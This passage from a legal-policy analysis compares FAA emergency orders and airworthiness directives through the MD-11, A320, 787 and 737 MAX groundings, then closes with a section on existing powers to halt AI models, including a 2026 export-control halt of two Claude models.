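Four days later the FAA sent directive 2025-23-51 to the MD-11's owners and operators. The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025) states that "further flight is prohibited until the airplane is inspected" and its operator has made any necessary repairs, using a method approved by the manager of the agency's Continued Operational Safety Branch. No approved method existed yet, and investigators were still looking for the cause. The 787 directive had the same structure, so Goglia's objection to ordering work that nobody can do would apply to this one too. But the FAA was more candid this time because it used the word "prohibited".

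The FAA was also stricter about moving the airplanes. Its 787 directive had not restricted special flight permits, but the MD-11 directive ruled them out unless the same branch manager approved one. This makes sense because an engine could fall off an empty airplane as easily as a full one. The restriction also made the eventual repair more laborious. ch-aviation reported that FedEx, the largest operator of the type, planned to send technicians to 16 places around the world to remove the pylons from 29 parked MD-11s and ship the pylons to Indianapolis and Memphis for maintenance.

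On November 14 the FAA replaced the directive with 2025-23-53, which kept the ban on the MD-11 and extended it to two related types, the DC-10 and the MD-10. Neither had been in the accident, but the FAA determined that they had the same unsafe condition because the structure that holds their engines is similar to the MD-11's.

The FAA estimated that the combined directive affected 167 airplanes on the US register. The extension added few of them. ch-aviation's *US FAA expands emergency airworthiness directive to DC-10s* (2025) counted seven active DC-10s in the United States, four of them owned by the aerial firefighting company 10 Tanker, and eleven DC-10s and MD-10s in storage. But later evidence supported the FAA's decision to extend the directive. Inspections after the crash found that part of a bearing in the engine mount had shifted out of place on three UPS MD-11s and one DC-10, according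 to Ryan's *NTSB*, an AVweb article about the investigators' May 2026 hearing.

Each directive took effect when an operator received it, or on December 1 for anyone who had not. MD-11 operators received the first directive on or soon after November 8. The FAA published that directive in the *Federal Register*, with the December 1 date, on November 14, the same day it issued the replacement. An MD-11 owner whom the FAA had failed to reach could in theory have kept flying lawfully for 23 days after the first directive, but only three US airlines used the type, and they were very unlikely to have missed the news.

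After the DC-10 crash of 1979, the FAA also began with emergency directives, then suspended the type certificate and barred foreign DC-10s. In 2025 it used only the directive, which did not apply to foreign-registered airplanes and so did not conflict with Article 33.

### A part that Boeing and the FAA had misjudged

The rear of each pylon hangs from the wing by a mount with two *lugs*, thick metal ears with a hole through them. Inside the mount is a *spherical bearing*, a steel ball in a ring called a race, which lets the joint move slightly under load. In its preliminary report the NTSB described fractures in the bearing and fatigue cracks in the lugs of the UPS airplane. (Fatigue cracks grow a little each time a part bears a load.)

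Boeing, which took over the MD-11 when it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, told operators in 2011 that these bearings had failed four times on three airplanes. It advised them to check the bearing whenever they inspected the structure around it, but it had concluded that a failure would not endanger a flight. The advice came in a *service letter*, which airlines may ignore. Flying's *NTSB Focuses on Maintenance Procedures on First Day of UPS Crash Hearing* notes that an airworthiness directive would have been mandatory.

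UPS never required the more detailed inspection. ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes UPS as saying it relied on Boeing's assurance that the problem was not a safety matter. UPS also said Boeing had added the new procedure to the maintenance manual but not to the federally approved maintenance schedule, which would have made it mandatory. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to extend the interval between inspections of the mount by 47 percent, from 19,900 cycles of takeoff and landing to 29,260. When it asked for the extension, Boeing had already received reports of seven flawed bearings.

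At the May hearing, Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged that they had not realized a broken bearing could lead the lugs to break. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy questioned whether anyone had fully considered the earlier reports before extending the interval. An FAA witness answered that the agency relies on the applicant for the data supporting such a request, according to AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design*.

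An ordinary directive in 2011, with time for public comment and no interruption to flights, could have made the bearing inspection mandatory. The FAA had the power to issue one, but it had not judged the condition unsafe, and it depended heavily on the manufacturer for the information it needed to make that judgment. A low legal threshold for emergency action helps little in such a case, because nobody thinks there is an emergency until an airplane crashes.

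### How the ban ended

On Monday, May 11, 2026, the FAA announced that it had approved Boeing's "protocol for safely returning MD-11 airplanes to service". Kulisch's *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* reports that FedEx had already flown a short test flight from Memphis on Saturday evening and sent one MD-11 to Los Angeles and another to Miami on Sunday. Sunday's flights were the first commercial MD-11 flights since November, 183 days after the first directive.

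The repair was smaller than many people had feared. The Associated Press reported that Boeing's plan called for a new spherical bearing and stepped-up inspections of the engine mounts. *FAA Clears MD-11s After Boeing Fix as FedEx Restarts Flights*, a news aggregator's summary on Particle.news, says the plan shortened the intervals between inspections. FedEx said it would fit new bearings in the rear mounts of both wing pylons, inspect the bulkheads there, and test-fly each airplane before using it again.

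The public learned most of this from FedEx. Rosenblatt's *FAA approves Boeing's fix to return the MD-11 to service* reported that Boeing declined to elaborate on its fix. Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review* reported that the FAA referred further questions to Boeing and the airlines.

The FAA does not appear to have issued a new directive to end the ban. It did not need to, because the existing directive required an approved method, and the agency approved one that Boeing supplied. FedEx described this as the FAA's approval of Boeing's "means of compliance". For the 787, the agency had instead issued a second directive.

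The FAA had also used an approval to release the Boeing 737-9 in January 2024. On January 5, a *door plug*, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet over Portland, Oregon, and within hours the FAA grounded 171 airplanes by emergency directive. On January 24, the FAA (2024) approved an inspection and maintenance process, based on data from 40 inspections, that each airplane had to complete before flying again.

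Ending a grounding by approval is quick and lets each airplane return as soon as its own work is done, but it leaves the terms of the return off the public record. The comment period on the MD-11 directive closed on January 8, four months before the FAA approved the protocol, so people had to comment before the repair had been developed. The families of the Louisville victims could not find what FedEx had to do in any rule. One of their lawyers said he hoped the FAA had examined the fix thoroughly.

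It is also unclear how far the directive requires an airline to carry out the stepped-up inspections. It prohibits flight until the operator has inspected and repaired the airplane by the approved method, but it sets no schedule for repeating the inspection five years later. If the approved method includes a schedule, the FAA could argue that an airline that skips an inspection is no longer complying. A new directive would settle this, and the agency left room for one by calling the November directives "interim action". At the May hearing, an FAA witness said that new bearings, inspections and life limits were all under consideration. A *life limit* is the number of cycles after which an operator must stop using a part.

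The MD-11 repair has no equivalent of the steel enclosure around the 787's batteries, because no enclosure can contain the loss of an engine. The MD-11's safety now depends on whether investigators identified the right part, and in July the NTSB was still months from its final report. The investigators probably did, since the cracks in the wreckage and the shifted bearings on other airplanes suggest the same fault. Jeff Guzzetti, a former crash investigator for the NTSB and the FAA, said he was confident the repair would work.

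Guzzetti was also surprised by how long the grounding lasted, given how quickly the NTSB had identified the main concerns. It lasted nearly twice as long as the 787's, for a much simpler repair. One likely reason is that the MD-11 is long out of production, so Boeing was under less pressure to hurry than with the 787, whose grounding blocked deliveries. The pressure came instead from FedEx, which wanted to fly the MD-11 until 2032 and helped Boeing develop the new part. The FAA's directive set no deadline for Boeing or for the FAA itself.

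In January, UPS retired its whole MD-11 fleet, about 9 percent of its aircraft, without waiting for an approved method to become available. It had already planned to retire them over the next several years. A temporary ban with no end date can become permanent for an owner who sees little value in keeping an old airplane parked.

### Could a directive retire the MD-11 for good?

In a letter of April 24, 2026, Morgan McGarvey, a member of Congress from Kentucky, urged the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently for all operators with another emergency directive, which would force the remaining aircraft into retirement (McGarvey, 2026). He wrote that at least ten MD-11s had been destroyed in accidents since 1990, and that the type had the highest rate of such losses per million departures of any wide-body airliner still flying in the United States. He also cited long-standing concerns about its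 instability on landing and the stress around its engine pylons.

The letter relies on three legal provisions. Two of them, section 39.5 of the FAA's regulations and section 44701, are the usual basis for a directive. McGarvey cites the third, section 44704, for the power to suspend or revoke a type certificate, but that section deals with issuing certificates, and the power to revoke them is in section 44709.

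Nothing in part 39 limits how long a directive can keep an airplane on the ground. The November directives had no end date, and EASA's 737 MAX directive of 2019 simply prohibited flights. So the FAA could probably have used a directive to ground the MD-11 indefinitely.

A permanent ban would be harder to defend. Boeing could have answered McGarvey's directive by proposing its new bearing as an alternative method of compliance. The agency would then have had to explain why an airplane with a sound engine mount was still unsafe, or write the directive to allow no alternatives, which would need its own justification.

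McGarvey's evidence would have helped only partly. A high accident rate suggests that something is wrong with a design but doesn't identify the unsafe condition, and trouble on landing is unrelated to a bearing in the pylon. The FAA would have needed to show that the landing behavior was itself unsafe and that nothing short of retirement could fix it, which it hadn't found in the 35 years it had let airlines fly the MD-11.

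The emergency procedure would have been the weakest part. The FAA needs good cause to skip public comment, but the MD-11 was already grounded in April 2026. The agency could have kept it grounded under the existing directive while it proposed a permanent ban and took comments, so it had no urgent reason to skip them.

Revoking the type certificate would fit McGarvey's request better, since his complaint was about the whole design. In practice, a life limit might come closer to what he wanted, because if the FAA set one on a structure too expensive to replace, owners would retire each airplane as it reached the limit. The agency did neither that spring, and about two weeks after McGarvey wrote, it approved Boeing's protocol.

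### The A320 and its ready repair

The Airbus A320 is a *fly-by-wire* airplane, meaning the pilots' controls send signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. One of these computers, the *elevator aileron computer* (ELAC), controls the elevators, which raise and lower the nose, and the ailerons, which roll the airplane.

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark began to descend without a command from its pilots. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) reported that the descent lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it. AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft* reported that investigators linked the event to intense solar radiation that had corrupted data.

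On Friday, November 28, Airbus sent airlines an alert asking for immediate action. EASA, which is responsible for the A320's design approval, made compliance compulsory the same day. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025) does not mention radiation, and it calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", based on Airbus's preliminary assessment. EASA was concerned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move sharply enough to overload the airplane's structure.

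EASA and the FAA acted on thin evidence by the standard the FAA had applied to the 737 MAX: a single event, from which the airplane had recovered within seconds, and a cause that engineers had not confirmed. But the repair took only a few hours, so requiring it unnecessarily would have done little harm. The affected computers ran a version called L104, and the directive required airlines to go back to L103+. Regulators would have been very unlikely to ground 6,000 airplanes for six months on the same evidence.

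The rule sorted airplanes into two groups. Group 1 airplanes had the L104 computer in one of the configurations Airbus had listed, and needed the change. Group 2 was every other A319, A320 and A321. Operators had no work to do on Group 2 airplanes but, to keep the fault from spreading, were not allowed to install the faulty version on them. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the published version of US directive 2025-24-51, applied to 2,007 airplanes on the US register, with about 550 in Group 1 and the other 1,450 or so in Group 2.

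The FAA estimated three hours of labor per airplane, at a cost of $255, or $140,250 for the US fleet. It had no figure for parts. By comparison, the 787 battery repair cost about $465,000 per airplane. Some of the computers accept new software while installed, and mechanics could update those in as little as the time between two flights. They had to replace the others. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) suggests that the airplanes needing new hardware were the older ones in the family.

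EASA's directive took effect at 23:59 UTC on Saturday, November 29, and required the change before an airplane's next flight after that, so an airline could keep the airplane flying through Saturday and work on it overnight. The FAA adopted EASA's requirements but made its own directive effective on receipt, and AirlineGeeks' *Airlines Begin Fleet Fixes After FAA A320 Directive* (2025) reported that the agency issued it late on Friday evening. On paper, US airlines therefore had to stop flying unmodified airplanes about a day before European airlines did.

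Both agencies let airlines fly an unmodified A320 to a place where mechanics could work on it. The airplane could make up to three flights, without passengers and without taking long routes far from a diversion airport. The A320 fault was rare and the autopilot had handled it, so a few more flights added very little risk. The MD-11 directive included no such standing permission.

Airbus (2025) announced that by Monday, December 1, fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 airplanes still needed the change. Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025) reported that this pace, more than 98 percent in three days, was faster than the industry had expected. A few airlines had a harder time. ARY News' *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus* reported that the Colombian carrier Avianca stopped taking bookings for dates up to December 8 and that JetBlue expected to cancel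 20 flights on Monday.

ch-aviation wrote that regulators had not grounded the A320, and most passengers would have agreed. Legally, though, an unmodified A320 was in much the same position as an MD-11, since its operator could not carry passengers until it had done the required work. People call such a rule a grounding when the work takes months and a recall when it takes an evening.

The quick result also depended on an earlier version of the computer that regulators already trusted and airlines could still install. The MD-11's bearing was the original design, so airlines had no earlier version to go back to.

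### What a precise repair leaves out

EASA's emergency directive specified exactly what airlines had to install, which made it easy to follow and to check. But it accepted only version L103+ of the computer. If Airbus had produced a corrected L105 the following month, an airline that installed it on a Group 1 airplane before making the required change would not have complied, unless EASA approved it as an alternative. The FAA's directive for the MD-11 avoided this problem by requiring only "a method approved by the Manager", which let the manager approve any fix engineers developed.

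The directive was less precise about which airplanes it covered. EASA defined Group 1 by reference to Airbus's alert, which Airbus revised twice by the end of Saturday, the second time to clarify which configurations were affected. EASA accepted later revisions automatically. The FAA tied its directive to the first revision and kept that reference when it published the directive on January 5, 2026, more than a month after the second revision. This was probably deliberate, since the published text is supposed to match what operators received in the emergency. By then nearly every airplane had the older software, so the difference can't have mattered much.

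EASA corrected these points in a permanent rule, *Airworthiness Directive* (2026), issued on July 8, 2026. The new directive keeps the original requirement but lists the faulty computers by part number. It also accepts any later computer that Airbus has cleared for installation, as long as it is not one of the faulty ones. Returning to old software also affected the flight manuals, and EASA took almost eight months to address this in a rule. Airlines had seven days from July 22 to amend the manuals of the Group 1 airplanes, following instructions that Airbus had first sent out the day after its alert.

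EASA had time to consult on this second directive. It published a draft on April 16 and took comments for two weeks. The emergency directive had already dealt with the danger over a weekend, so no airplanes had to stay grounded while EASA worked out the details.

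## The order and the directive compared

Either an emergency order or an emergency directive can force an airline to park its airplanes on the day the FAA acts. The two differ mainly in what the agency must find beforehand, which aircraft it can ground and how the ban ends.

| | Emergency order | Emergency directive |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The Administrator's opinion that an air safety emergency requires immediate action | An unsafe condition, likely in other products of the same type design, plus good cause to skip prior comment |
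| Who signs | The Administrator | A manager in the Aircraft Certification Service |
| Who must obey | Whoever the order describes | Operators of US-registered aircraft of the type |
| From when | Immediately, unless the order sets another time | On receipt; for everyone else, from the effective date in the *Federal Register* |
| Foreign-registered aircraft | Can include those in US territory, within the limits of Article 33 | None |
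| Exceptions | Only those the drafters write in | Alternative methods of compliance, and special flight permits unless the directive restricts them |
| How it ends | Another FAA order | For each airplane, when its operator complies; for the rule itself, by rulemaking |
| Penalties | Fines per flight, loss of certificates | The same |
| Court review | A court of appeals, on a petition within 60 days | The same in practice |

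### Findings, reach and endings

An order requires an easier finding than a directive does, but the difference is smaller than the wording of the two tests suggests. The FAA found the 787 unsafe in only a few sentences, before anyone knew why the batteries had failed. If the same part has failed twice, the agency can usually meet either test. It needs the order when the danger is not in a product, as with harnesses or tired air traffic controllers, or when it cannot yet tell whether a product is the source.

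Section 46105(c) gives the emergency power to the Administrator, so Elwell signed the 737 MAX order himself. Ali Bahrami, the manager of the directorate for large airplanes, signed the published version of the 787 directive under delegated authority. A directive therefore lets the FAA's engineers ground a fleet without first persuading the agency's political leadership, although the current draft manual requires staff to alert the Administrator.

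Each instrument also covers some airplanes that the other doesn't. A directive depends on US registration, so it applies to a US-registered airplane that a foreign airline leases and flies between two foreign cities. On a plain reading, the MAX order did not cover such an airplane, because the airline is not a US certificated operator and the flight never enters US territory. But the order did cover a foreign-registered MAX flown by a US airline, which a directive would not have covered.

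An order can take effect for everyone at once, but the U.S. Code requires the FAA to serve it on the people it affects. This is simple when an order concerns one company, but the MAX order covered anyone who might fly the type in the United States, and the FAA could not have listed them all in advance. The FAA filed the order with the *Federal Register* at 5 p.m. on the day Elwell signed it, and it appeared in print five days later. The 787 directive took 37 days to appear, but the only US operator of the aircraft already had it.

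An order is more likely than a directive to omit a needed exception, because its drafters have to think of each one themselves, often within hours, while Part 39 supplies standard exceptions for every directive. The drafters of the MAX order included exceptions for airplanes in the air, repair flights and test flights, but the drafters of the open-door order forgot to include one for skydivers.

The FAA can end an order more easily than a directive. Section 46105(a) lets it amend, modify or suspend an order in whatever way, and with whatever notice, it decides. The sentence granting that power does not mention regulations, so the FAA needs another rulemaking to withdraw a directive. An airline, though, can usually return its airplanes to service more easily under a directive, because each one can fly once the required work on it is done, while an order can ground a whole fleet until the Administrator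 acts. The FAA can avoid this by including in the order a way for operators to resume flights, as it did in 2018 when it let them apply to use particular harnesses.

### Penalties

The maximum fines have risen since 2019:

| Who violates the ban | Maximum per flight in the 2019 order | Maximum per flight now |
|---|---|---|
| Individual or small business | $13,333 | $17,062 |
| Pilot or other licensed crew member | $1,466 | $1,875 |
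| Larger company | No figure given | $75,000 |

In the MAX order, the FAA also warned pilots and airlines that they could lose their certificates. Anyone who disobeyed was liable to a penalty for each flight, but the FAA did not specify the dollar amount for a large airline.

The current figures come from the Department of Transportation's *Revisions to Civil Penalty Amounts, 2025* (2024). The first two rose with inflation. In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress raised the third from an inflation-adjusted $41,577. Agencies normally update these amounts every January, but Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told them to keep the 2025 levels. The update depends on the October consumer price index, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not produce because of the 2025 government shutdown.

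Violating a directive carries the same maximum civil penalties as violating an order. The U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* applies one scale to a list of chapters that includes 401 and 447. The FAA cited a section of chapter 401, along with section 46105(c), as authority for the MAX order, and it issues directives under chapter 447.

If airlines had flown all 74 US-registered MAXs five times a day despite the ban, fines at today's maximum would total $27.75 million a day. The threat of losing its certificate is a still stronger deterrent, because an airline without one cannot fly its other airplanes either. If an operator keeps flying, the FAA can also sue in federal district court to enforce an order or a regulation.

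### Which court, and by when

Section 46110 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Judicial review*, lets anyone with a "substantial interest" in an FAA order challenge it in a federal court of appeals. They can file in the D.C. Circuit or in the circuit where they live or have their main place of business. They must file within 60 days after the FAA issues the order, and the court may accept a later petition only if there were reasonable grounds for the delay. The court can change or set aside any part of the order, send the matter back to the FAA, or suspend the order while the case is pending. Only the Supreme Court can review the court's decision.

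Courts have reviewed directives under section 46110, which covers "orders", even though a directive is a regulation. Rogers (2018) did so for the D.C. Circuit in *Airmotive Engineering Corporation and Engine Components International, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration*. Benavides (1996) did the same for the Fifth Circuit in *Fliteline Maintenance v. Hinson* and called the directive a "final order". In the DC-10 case, Robb treated SFAR 40, also a regulation, as an order that only a court of appeals could review. None of the three judges explained why a regulation counts as an order. Still, the practice seems settled, and an airline that challenged a directive in district court would risk missing the 60-day deadline.

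The start of the 60-day period for suing is less clear for an emergency directive. The FAA issued the 787 directive on January 16, 2013, Bahrami signed the version for publication on February 1, and it appeared on February 22. The deadline would have been March 17, April 2 or April 23, depending on which date started the period. A careful airline would have used the earliest, since the directive already bound it. But the public could comment until April 8, so an airline that waited to see how the FAA answered its comments might have lost the right to sue.

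Section 46110 also generally limits the court to objections that someone raised in the agency's proceeding. This limit should rarely hurt a challenger in an emergency, because the statute excuses anyone who had a reasonable ground for not objecting earlier, and the FAA will have held no proceeding in which to object.

### How far courts defer

Few courts have ruled on either instrument, and none seems to have decided a challenge to an emergency directive that grounded a whole aircraft type. Courts have sided with the FAA in every case except the one on foreign DC-10s.

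Courts accept the agency's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supports them, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might find adequate. *Airmotive* shows how lenient this standard is. The FAA had ordered owners of small airplanes to remove a company's replacement engine cylinders in stages because the top of the cylinder could separate from the barrel in flight. The agency estimated that one cylinder in 1,000 failed, at least 32 times the rate of the original manufacturer's cylinders. With six cylinders to an engine, this meant a failure in about one single-engine airplane in 166.

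The manufacturer argued for a failure rate of 0.62 per 1,000 cylinders, based on 23 failures among 37,000. It also pointed out that pilots had landed safely after failures and that other FAA guidelines classed a partial loss of power as minor. Rogers accepted the FAA's count and held that the agency could call the same event minor in one analysis and hazardous in another. The FAA had explained that losing a fifth of an engine's power cuts an airplane's rate of climb by 40 percent. Neither the statute nor the regulations define "unsafe condition", so the manufacturer had no fixed standard to hold the agency to.

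But the FAA had spent three years on that directive. It reopened the comment period twice, had a team of its own experts review the evidence, and then relaxed the schedule for removing the cylinders. A court reviewing an emergency directive would have a much smaller record. It would probably still defer on whether the airplane was dangerous, especially just after a crash. A challenger might do better by attacking the finding of good cause, which the FAA must make for an emergency directive but, on the wording of section 46105(c), not for an emergency order. Even if that challenge succeeded, the Administrator could replace the directive with an order the same day.

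In *Fliteline*, the court accepted an unusually broad use of the directive. The FAA had told operators to check whether a certain repair shop or either of two mechanics had worked on their turbine engines. The shop's owner had falsified maintenance records and pleaded guilty to making false statements, and the agency suspected that at least 500 engines were affected. The court held that the danger went beyond ordinary maintenance, and that it did not matter whether the shop's work had caused the crash that started the investigation. A directive can therefore address bad workmanship if it affects enough engines. However, the opinion is unpublished and is generally not binding precedent.

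Two courts have reviewed emergency orders under section 46105(c), and they used different tests. In *Don R. Ickes v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2002), the Third Circuit asked only whether finding an emergency was a "clear error of judgment" with no rational basis in fact. Ickes had invited the public to a weekend of flying at his private airfield in Pennsylvania, where he planned to fly an unregistered two-seat airplane without a valid pilot certificate. The FAA had already fined him twice, most recently $28,000, and revoked his student certificate for endangering people on the ground. The FAA issued the emergency order the day before the event, and the court upheld it.

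In *Warbird Adventures, Inc. and Thom Richard v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2021), the D.C. Circuit asked whether substantial evidence supported the FAA's finding of an emergency. Warbird gave paid flying lessons in a P-40, a Second World War fighter, although FAA rules forbid carrying people for pay in that category of aircraft. The company kept giving lessons after inspectors told it to stop, kept advertising them after a formal letter, and would not promise to stop. The judges found that these facts together were enough to support the finding, though perhaps none would have been enough alone.

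The D.C. Circuit applied its test generously, though the test sounds stricter than the statute because it requires evidence and not just the Administrator's opinion. The judgment mentions no accident or fault in the airplane, and the "emergency" was mostly that Warbird would not obey an existing rule. Like the *Fliteline* opinion, the judgment is unpublished.

Ickes and Warbird had both ignored repeated warnings, while the airlines flying the MAX had broken no rule. Still, the MAX order would very probably have passed either test, because by March 13 the FAA had found similarities between the two crashes.

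A lawsuit is unlikely to end a grounding early. The Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the *Fliteline* directive while it considered the case, and Robb quoted an earlier ruling that courts usually decline emergency relief. The courts took about seven months to decide *Fliteline*, 13 for *Ickes* and 18 for *Airmotive*. At that pace, the 787 would have been flying again before any ruling. The MAX was grounded for 20 months, so a court might have ruled in time, but by then the evidence for the order would have been much stronger than on the first day.

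### Why did the FAA use an order in 2019?

The FAA does not appear to have explained why it grounded the MAX by order instead of by directive. Four explanations seem plausible, but the other groundings count against some of them.

The FAA may have issued an order rather than a directive because it had not identified a defect. The documents give this explanation some support. In the order, the agency wrote only of a "possibility of a shared cause" that needed further investigation. In its 2020 rescission, the FAA said it identified an unsafe condition after issuing the order.

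However, the FAA did not know the cause of the failures when it issued the 787 and MD-11 directives either. It had already found an unsafe condition in the MAX when it issued its November 2018 directive on unwanted nose-down commands. It could have replaced that directive with one that prohibited flight, reasoning that a checklist might not be enough protection.

A weaker version of the explanation is still plausible. With the 787 and the MD-11, the FAA could point to parts that had failed, namely two burned batteries and an engine that had come off with its pylon. On March 13, 2019, it had only signs that the second MAX crash resembled the first. A directive would have required it to find that the airplane was unsafe in a way that its November directive had not fixed. An order let it stop the flights without making that finding. The order also let the agency avoid admitting that the November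 directive might have failed, although no document shows that this was a motive.

The lack of an approved repair does not explain why the FAA grounded the MAX by order, because the agency had no approved repair for the 787 or the MD-11 either when it grounded them by directive. Boeing was further along with the MAX, having sent the FAA its plan for new software in January. The day before the FAA's order, EASA had issued a directive that simply prohibited the MAX from flying. The FAA may have wanted to avoid the criticism that Goglia had made of the 787 directive, but it later used a directive again for the MD-11.

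The FAA's 2019 order expressly covered every MAX in US territory, including foreign airplanes, which a directive could not have stopped. This was a real advantage, but it is doubtful that the FAA chose the order for that reason. The advantage would have been more useful in 2013, when the FAA grounded the 787 while several foreign airlines were still free to fly theirs to the United States. The FAA nevertheless chose a directive then and relied on other countries to follow. By the time it grounded the MAX, most major regulators had already done so, and Canada had joined them a few hours earlier. The FAA could also have issued a directive for US airplanes and a short order for foreign ones, much as EASA had divided its own ban.

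The decision came from the top of government. *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes* (Reints, 2019) reported that President Trump announced the order from the White House that Wednesday afternoon. Boeing said it had recommended the grounding to the FAA but still had full confidence in the airplane. The article is timestamped 3:06 p.m., about two hours before the FAA filed the order for publication.

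The president's announcement does not show that the White House chose an order over a directive, or that it overruled the FAA on whether to ground the aircraft. The inspector general found that FAA officials had been waiting for better data, and new data arrived that day. An order would have suited a decision made at that level, because Congress gave the power to issue one to the head of the agency, and only one person has to sign it. But the FAA had produced the 787 directive in less than a day, so it did not need an order to act quickly.

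Elwell may also have chosen an order because he had signed the open-door order a year earlier, which gave the agency a recent example to copy, but this is only a guess. Of the four explanations, the weaker version of the first has the best support, and it is compatible with senior officials having made the decision. If they wanted the airplane grounded that afternoon, and the engineers could not yet say what was wrong with it beyond what they had found in November, an order was the obvious choice.

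### The emergency regulation

The FAA could also have grounded the MAX by issuing a regulation under section 46105(c), which covers regulations as well as orders. The agency used the older version of this power at least three times in the 1970s, for two security rules against hijackers and for SFAR 40, the DC-10 ban.

In September 1971 the FAA proposed a set of airline security rules and took comments until late December. Hijackings then rose sharply. On January 31, 1972, the agency issued one part of the proposal, the screening of passengers and carry-on bags, as an emergency regulation (FAA, 1972). Airlines had to have a screening system in use before February 6. The original proposal would have given them 90 days just to submit their security programs.

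In December 1972 the FAA issued another emergency regulation, which required airports to have a law enforcement officer at each passenger checkpoint by February 6, 1973. An association of airport operators sued because the agency had not asked for comments first. A federal district court temporarily blocked the rule the day before the deadline, but lifted the block a week later. Smith (1973) reasoned in *Airport Operators Council International v. Shaffer* that airports stood to lose only money, while passengers could lose their lives. He noted that 26 hijackings took place during the nine months the FAA spent on public procedures for earlier rules.

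Smith treated the emergency power and good cause as separate grounds, either of which was enough to skip notice. That supports relying on the emergency power alone, but the FAA had not tested this, because it had also found good cause for both security rules. Robb noted that SFAR 40 had also taken effect without notice under both provisions.

An emergency regulation could have prohibited anyone from flying a MAX in the United States or a US-registered MAX anywhere. It would have covered foreign airplanes, within the limits of Article 33, and the privately owned American airplanes abroad that the order seems to have missed. The Administrator would not have needed to find an unsafe condition. Only orders must be served on the people they affect, so the FAA could have bound people it could not identify by publishing the regulation.

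The main disadvantage is that a regulation is formally harder to end, because the agency can suspend its orders as it sees fit but not its regulations. This may not matter much in practice, since the FAA withdrew SFAR 40 after 37 days.

The FAA may also see little need for an emergency regulation when an order as broad as the one on the MAX has nearly the same effect. Losing the DC-10 case might have discouraged the agency from using regulations this way too, although the court objected to the breach of the treaty, not to the use of a regulation.

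The strongest argument for the emergency regulation is that it requires the agency to begin a proceeding immediately. The FAA invited comments on SFAR 40 when it issued the regulation. If it had done the same when it grounded the MAX, a formal proceeding would have opened that day instead of 512 days later.

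## How existing powers to halt AI models are built

By the end of 2026, governments had ordered a halt to a major AI service at least three times, each time under a law written for another purpose. Italy used data protection law against ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025, and the United States used export controls against two Claude models in 2026. The European Union has a law that lets it take an AI model off the market, but it has not yet used that power.

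### The American halt of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting the models or transferring them to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The law firm called this use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented.

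Export regulations list the goods and technologies that companies need a license to send abroad. Anthropic received an *is-informed letter*, in which the department tells one company that it also needs a license for something else. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter covered a French engineer on a work visa in California as well as a customer in Paris.

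In principle, Americans could have kept using both models. But according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. An airworthiness directive also depends on nationality, but an aircraft's nationality is easier to check because its registration is painted on the outside.

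Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, that would let people use Fable 5 for restricted cybersecurity tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. The company considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government had not disclosed the order, so outsiders could not easily judge who was right.

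The letter worked much like an emergency order. It went to one named company and took effect at once, and the head of the department signed it. Like the 787 directive, it also allowed an activity only with an approval that nobody yet had.

The letter came with fewer safeguards than an FAA order, though. An FAA order has to state findings of fact, and airlines can challenge it in a court of appeals. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its chapter on judicial review. Anthropic could still have argued that the letter was unconstitutional, but its case would have been harder to bring than an airline's.

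By the end of June the department had authorized release to specific trusted partners. The halt ended after 18 days, on June 30, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a license was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Export controls are a poor tool for a safety problem because they regulate only what reaches foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, it could lawfully have kept offering Fable 5 to every American, including any who knew the jailbreak. It halted the model for everyone only because it couldn't. Anthropic did not object to the government having a power of this kind, but said it wanted a statutory process for blocking unsafe deployments that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

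### No federal emergency statute for AI

No federal statute appears to give any official the power over AI models that section 46105(c) gives the FAA Administrator over aviation. The June letter is indirect evidence of this. If Commerce or any other department could have stopped a model because of a safety emergency, it would have had little reason to treat a jailbreak as an export problem.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies by September 2026. The investigation could force executives to testify (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*). But to stop a company quickly, the FTC would first have to persuade a federal judge to issue an injunction, whereas the FAA can act without one.

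State laws don't fill the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report such incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that fines under the New York law reach $1 million for a first violation.

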